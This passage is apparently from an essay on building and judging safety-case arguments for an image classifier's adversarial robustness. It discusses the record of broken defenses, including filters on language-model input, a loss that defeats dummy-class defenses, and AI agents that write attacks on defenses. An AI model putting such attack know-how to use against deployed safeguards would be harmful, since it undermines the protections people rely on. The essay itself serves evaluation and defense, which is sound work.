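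The reviewers also asked how long a safety case remains valid. The argument relied on the absence of certain abilities, some of which DeepMind was working to improve, and the reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in the argument what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Attacks on the classifier will improve even if the classifier does not change, so its developers need to say in advance which new results would reopen the ninth defeater.

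## Judging the doubt about attacks that nobody has tried

In their keypad argument, Goodenough and colleagues word the completeness defeater as "Unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified." The classifier's version would be "Unless not all attack classes relevant to this model have been identified." In other words, the developers' list may be missing a relevant kind of attack. This doubt is nearly the same as the developers' ninth defeater, that PGD fails for an unlisted reason. If PGD missed adversarial examples, some other search would find them, and the developers have either not thought of that search or not carried it out well.

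This wording makes the doubt easier to compare with the record of published attacks but is a little too narrow. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests. With the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in either three of four test settings or none, depending on which text filled a slot inside the defense. A stronger attack would not have exposed this problem. Developers who ask only about missing attacks could overlook such a flaw, so the card for the ninth defeater should keep its broader wording.

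### How large the doubt is

Developers need a rough idea of how large the doubt is before they accept it as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest collecting statistics when a doubt is hard to assess directly. In their example, people review the alarms raised by a program checker. The harm from a wrongly dismissed alarm is hard to estimate, but developers can find out how often reviewers make mistakes. The equivalent statistic for robustness claims is how often later attacks have overturned published evaluations.

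Seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses masked their gradients, so the starting odds of masking are 7 to 2. Dividing these odds by 3.2, the likelihood ratio for passing all five symptom tests, gives the 52% chance of masking mentioned earlier.

That figure is only an illustration, because the ratio came from invented detection rates. The 7-to-2 odds are also uncertain, because they come from only nine cases. A 95% confidence interval for the share of masked defenses runs from 40% to 97%, which would put the final figure between about 17% and more than 90%.

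The nine defenses may also be the wrong comparison. They were new in 2018, and the two without masked gradients both used adversarial training. If the developers' classifier uses only adversarial training, it is most similar to those two.

Besides running the symptom tests, the developers have tried the attacks designed for three obstacles: non-differentiable steps, randomness and long computations. Six of the seven masked defenses contained at least one of these obstacles. If the matching attacks would have exposed all six, that leaves one masked defense and two unmasked ones, and the same calculation gives about 14% instead of 52%. That figure is too favourable, however, because researchers compiled the list of obstacles from these same defenses, so the list would naturally cover them.

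A model can mask its gradients and still meet a modest claim, such as 50% accuracy under attack. Of the seven defenses that masked their gradients, Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy under attack and the other six kept 9% or less. If masked models in general behave like these seven, the chance that masking makes the 50% claim false is 6/7 of the chance of masking, or between 12% and 45%.

Whether a risk of that size is acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do. Even 45% may be tolerable for a program that sorts holiday photographs, because few people would attack it and a wrong label does little harm, but 12% would be far too high for a program that reads ballots.

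### The record since 2018

Later studies mostly found higher break rates. The table combines the history in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* with two results from 2025 on defenses for language models. One is from a study by Zhan and colleagues, as reported in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), and the other is from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

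| Study | Defenses | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Detectors of adversarial images | 10 of 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Image classifiers | 7 of 9 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Image classifiers | 13 of 13 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | Filters for malicious instructions in a language model's input | 8 of 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Several kinds, for language models | 12 of 12 |

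Together these studies broke 50 of 52 defenses, but this 96% rate is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the next one will fail. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to introduce a failure that affects many defenses at once. Studies that find no flaw are also less likely to be published. Some models also keep their standing for years. Talluri took ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking, with listed robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%.

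A recent case matches the developers' situation closely. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a CIFAR-10 defense that gives every class a "dummy" partner. Training steers adversarial examples of cats towards the dummy cat class, and the classifier then reports a dummy cat as a cat. Suppose an altered photograph of a cat receives these scores:

| Output | Score | Reported label |
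|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | Cat |
| Dummy cat | 6 | Cat |
| Dog | 3 | Dog |
| Dummy dog | 1 | Dog |

An ordinary attack is designed to push a cat score below some other score. It has done so here, since 2 is less than 6, but the classifier still outputs "cat". To cause an error, the attacker has to make the highest dog score exceed both cat scores. Yu and colleagues designed a loss that lowers the two cat scores together. At ε = 8/255, a leading defense of this type had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack. Until March 2026, a claim of at least 50% accuracy at this ε would have looked safe.

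None of the eight warning signs describes this failure. The gradients were usable, but the attack optimized the wrong objective. The cause was still familiar, because Tramèr and colleagues had described attacks with the wrong loss six years earlier. Like them, Nasr and colleagues needed only to adapt existing ideas carefully. Smith and colleagues trace a similar problem in privacy research to fixed attacks with fixed settings.

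Most of this record is therefore weak evidence that whole classes of attack remain undiscovered, and much stronger evidence that evaluators apply the known classes badly. This barely helps the developers, because some of the doubt about the ninth defeater becomes doubt about whether they eliminated the other eight, as they thought they had.

### Whether the doubt is general or specific

Doubt about unknown attacks applies to every security claim. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise more doubts, and say that engineers stop when further doubts are no longer credible. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly concede that nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete, so an argument based on one shows only that its authors know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. If this uncertainty were enough to reject a claim, engineers could never approve any system.

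*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers hold defenses to a harsher standard than attacks. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, whereas a defense has to work across many models, datasets and attackers. On this view, treating every imaginable attack as an objection penalises defenses for being incomplete in a way that no defense can avoid.

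These are good reasons to tolerate a doubt that is equally strong for every system. But Bloomfield and Rushby want a justification to be "indefeasible", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Experience justifies accepting the risk of a third fault in their two-fault example, but experience with new defenses against adversarial examples is a reason not to accept the risk of an attack that nobody has tried.

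The answer should therefore depend on the classifier's design. If it contains a new defensive component, the record is a specific reason to doubt the inference from "our attacks failed" to "few adversarial examples exist". The developers must then investigate the doubt instead of accepting it as a residual risk. If the classifier uses only standard adversarial training, the doubt is closer to the general kind, since that method has withstood years of attacks. The developers would still have to show that the risk is below their threshold, and their margin of 50 images is small.

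### What to do when the doubt is too large

The developers could restrict the claim to the attacks they ran: "PGD and the listed attacks leave at least 50% of test inputs correctly classified." Hardly any doubt about unknown attacks applies to this claim. But nobody would deploy a classifier merely because PGD fails against it. Somebody still has to infer that it will withstand the attackers it meets in use, and the defeater now applies to that inference:

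- **Claim:** Attackers will be unable to break more than half of the images.
  - **Subclaim:** The named attacks leave at least 50% of test inputs correctly classified.
  - **Inference rule:** If the named attacks fail on an image, other attackers will fail on it too.
    - **Undercutting:** Unless an attacker uses a method that is not among those named.

The doubt now belongs to the argument for the whole system, and it is as large as before. The restriction is still useful if the people responsible for that system know more about likely attackers than the classifier's developers do. The main danger is that they may overlook it and mistake the new claim for the old one.

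Restricting the claim by the attacker's resources works better than restricting it by attack method. Nasr and colleagues point out that cryptographers usually define security against every possible attacker within certain limits on computation. The developers could similarly limit their claim to attackers who see only the final label and can submit 1,000 images. Untested methods would still be a concern, but fewer would fit within those limits, which the developers would have to enforce. Nasr and colleagues also warn that a defense isn't secure if breaking it takes only a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

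Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% would leave room for moderately better attacks. It would do little about masking, because six of the seven masked defenses would have missed even a 10% threshold. The dummy-class defense, at 29.52%, would have narrowly missed a 30% threshold.

A certified bound is a proof that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer for a given image. If the developers had such proofs at 8/255 for at least half of the test images, they would no longer need a complete list of attacks, but they would have to defend the proofs, their assumptions and the software that checks them. Proofs that cover changes this large are hard to get. One method, randomized smoothing, averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it requires a lot of computation, and its guarantees typically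 cover only changes too small for people to see.

The usual form of smoothing also certifies only up to a limit on the total (Euclidean) distance from the original image. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, so the certificate would have to reach that far to cover the developers' whole range, and it would cover nothing beyond that distance. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, notes that an attacker needs only one undefended route.

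The developers could also rely on safeguards elsewhere in the system, such as a person who checks important decisions, so that the classifier could fail without causing serious harm. They would need evidence that the safeguards still work when the classifier is under attack. Without such evidence, a detector of altered images would be a poor choice, since Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten they tried. *Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends using signals that an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as where an input came from, and combining mechanisms that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once.

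If none of these responses is good enough, the assessor should reject the argument, even though people may then have to do without a classifier that is in fact robust.

### When to reopen the argument

A decision to accept the doubt holds only for the evidence available at the time. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) propose including evidence in the argument that the developers don't have yet. They begin with a defeater, list the evidence that could resolve it, and add inference rules for how much confidence each combination of evidence would give. They rate confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and mark evidence that doesn't exist yet as "unavailable".

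Their simplest example is a sorting routine that may contain a defect. Code inspection and successful tests together give only moderate confidence that it doesn't, because neither can prove that defects are absent. A formal proof would raise confidence to high, so the argument lists one and marks it as unavailable.

For the classifier's completeness defeater, the rules might be:

| Evidence | Confidence that no missing attack would defeat the claim |
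|---|---|
| The developers' own tests and a review of published attacks | Low |
| The same, plus a failed attempt by outside specialists to break this classifier | Moderate |
| Certificates at 8/255 for at least half of the test images | High |

These levels are judgements, and Diemert and colleagues ask developers to justify each one. The table includes outside specialists because Barrett and colleagues think developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and recommend external challengers whose explicit task is to find flaws in the argument.

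Low confidence in one part of an assurance argument can limit confidence in the claims that depend on it. In Diemert and colleagues' air traffic control example, nobody had yet shown that a set of simulations covered the known hazardous scenarios. Confidence in the simulations was therefore low, which prevented high confidence in the claim that controllers would detect duplicate aircraft codes in time. Diemert and colleagues also point out that listing doubts does not remove confirmation bias. It changes the question from whether the subclaims support the main claim to whether any doubts have been missed, and that question needs its own argument.

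The pattern also allows for counter-evidence that lowers confidence, which makes it suitable for reopening rules. The developers could agree on these before deployment:

| Event | What it reopens | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A new attack breaks a related defense | The completeness defeater | Adapt the attack and run it on the 550 surviving images |
| The developers retrain the classifier or change a component | All eight eliminations | Repeat the symptom tests and matched attacks |
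| Someone finds a bug in the attack library | Every elimination that used the library | Correct the bug and rerun those attacks |
| People start using the classifier where errors do more harm | The decision to accept the residual risk | Compare the risk with the new threshold |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that adversarial examples built on one public defense can also work against private defenses of the same family, even if the attacker has no gradients from them and never queries them. A classifier trained in the same way as a broken one should therefore count as "related" to it, however different its code is.

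The attack on dummy classes shows how the first rule would work. If the developers' classifier had dummy classes, they would run the new attack immediately. If it had none, they would check whether anything else in their model could let an attack meet its own success criterion without changing the final label. They might find nothing and close the defeater again within a day.

Until they have finished, the completeness defeater should no longer count as an accepted residual risk, so the 50% claim is unsupported again. The developers need to decide in advance whether the classifier stays in use during that time.

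### Agents that write attacks

Developers could reduce the doubt about untried attacks by having AI agents attack the classifier. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built a test of how well agents can do this, using 75 defenses. Of these, 51 are implementations of published research and 24 are teaching exercises with simple, readable code. The agent receives the defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter them, and has to return altered images. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original level.

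The agent works in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on published defenses in the first version of the study, and its results show where the agent stopped making progress.

| Stage | Published defenses completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a standard form | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find adversarial examples with one step of FGSM | 13 |
| Break it with PGD | 11 |

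Many of the failures had nothing to do with robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. But gradient masking also stopped the agents, which never found the right fix when a gradient was available but pointed in a useless direction.

The conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses, and several agents together broke 37% of those defenses and 87% of the exercises. Agents have become much better at software work since these mid-2025 results, so 37% is best treated as a minimum for what they can do in late 2026.

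An agent's success in breaking a defense is easy to verify, but its failure is strong evidence of robustness only if the agent breaks most breakable defenses. Suppose all 51 published defenses are breakable and agents break 37% of them. If an evaluator thinks a new defense has a 52% chance of being breakable, the agents' failure to break it lowers that chance only to about 41%. If the agents could break 90% of breakable defenses, their failure would lower it to about 10%.

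The benchmark's definition of a break also differs from the developers' claim. The benchmark counts a defense as broken if an attack halves its accuracy. The defenses averaged 85.8% without an attack, and half of that is about 43%. An agent that reduced such a classifier to 45% would refute a claim of 50% but would not meet the benchmark's definition. The developers should therefore count the images the agent breaks instead of using the benchmark's classification.

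Agents that follow these four stages apply known methods to unfamiliar code. This reduces the doubt about careless evaluation, which accounts for most of the record, but provides little evidence about methods nobody has invented. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) propose new attack algorithms, test them and build on the results without human help. Against language models, their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper recommends this kind of automated research as a minimum standard for evaluating defenses.

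Attackers can use the same agents, and better agents make it more likely that someone will find any undiscovered weakness in a classifier while it is in use. An evaluation that was thorough when the developers wrote their argument may therefore go out of date sooner. But repeating it is cheap (an attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in the first version of the study), so the developers could add "a stronger attack-writing agent becomes available" to their reopening rules.

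### Language models that propose defeaters

A language model can also look for gaps in the argument itself. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Lutz and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 individual claims from two assurance cases and asked it for defeaters. The case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams had 103 defeaters written by human analysts, and the case for a drone's battery had 20. The model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17.

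GPT-3.5 had particular trouble identifying defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one could give a false reading, but GPT-3.5 missed this defeater. A completeness defeater also challenges an unstated assumption. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its miss rate does not show what current models would miss.

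For the drone, the model also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the analysts had left out, including one in which the drone uses extra power to dodge obstacles such as attacking birds. The analysts' list was therefore incomplete, but the comparison doesn't show how much is still missing, because it can't reveal a defeater that is absent from both lists.

Longer lists also need someone to judge them. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) examined how two safety experts had rated 171 defeaters written by a language model. The experts scored each one on what the flaw was, where it applied and why it mattered. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is

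κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases in which the experts agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The highest value was 0.442. For the reasons behind defeaters about a car's cruise control, the experts agreed in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57%, so kappa was slightly negative.

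Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the ratings, and it reached an average F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) of 0.84 out of 1. The software can apply a standard consistently, but it learned that standard from the experts, so it has the same blind spots. The classifier's developers have a better test for some suggestions. If a model proposes a specific way that PGD might fail, they can build that attack and count how many of the 550 images it causes the classifier to misclassify.
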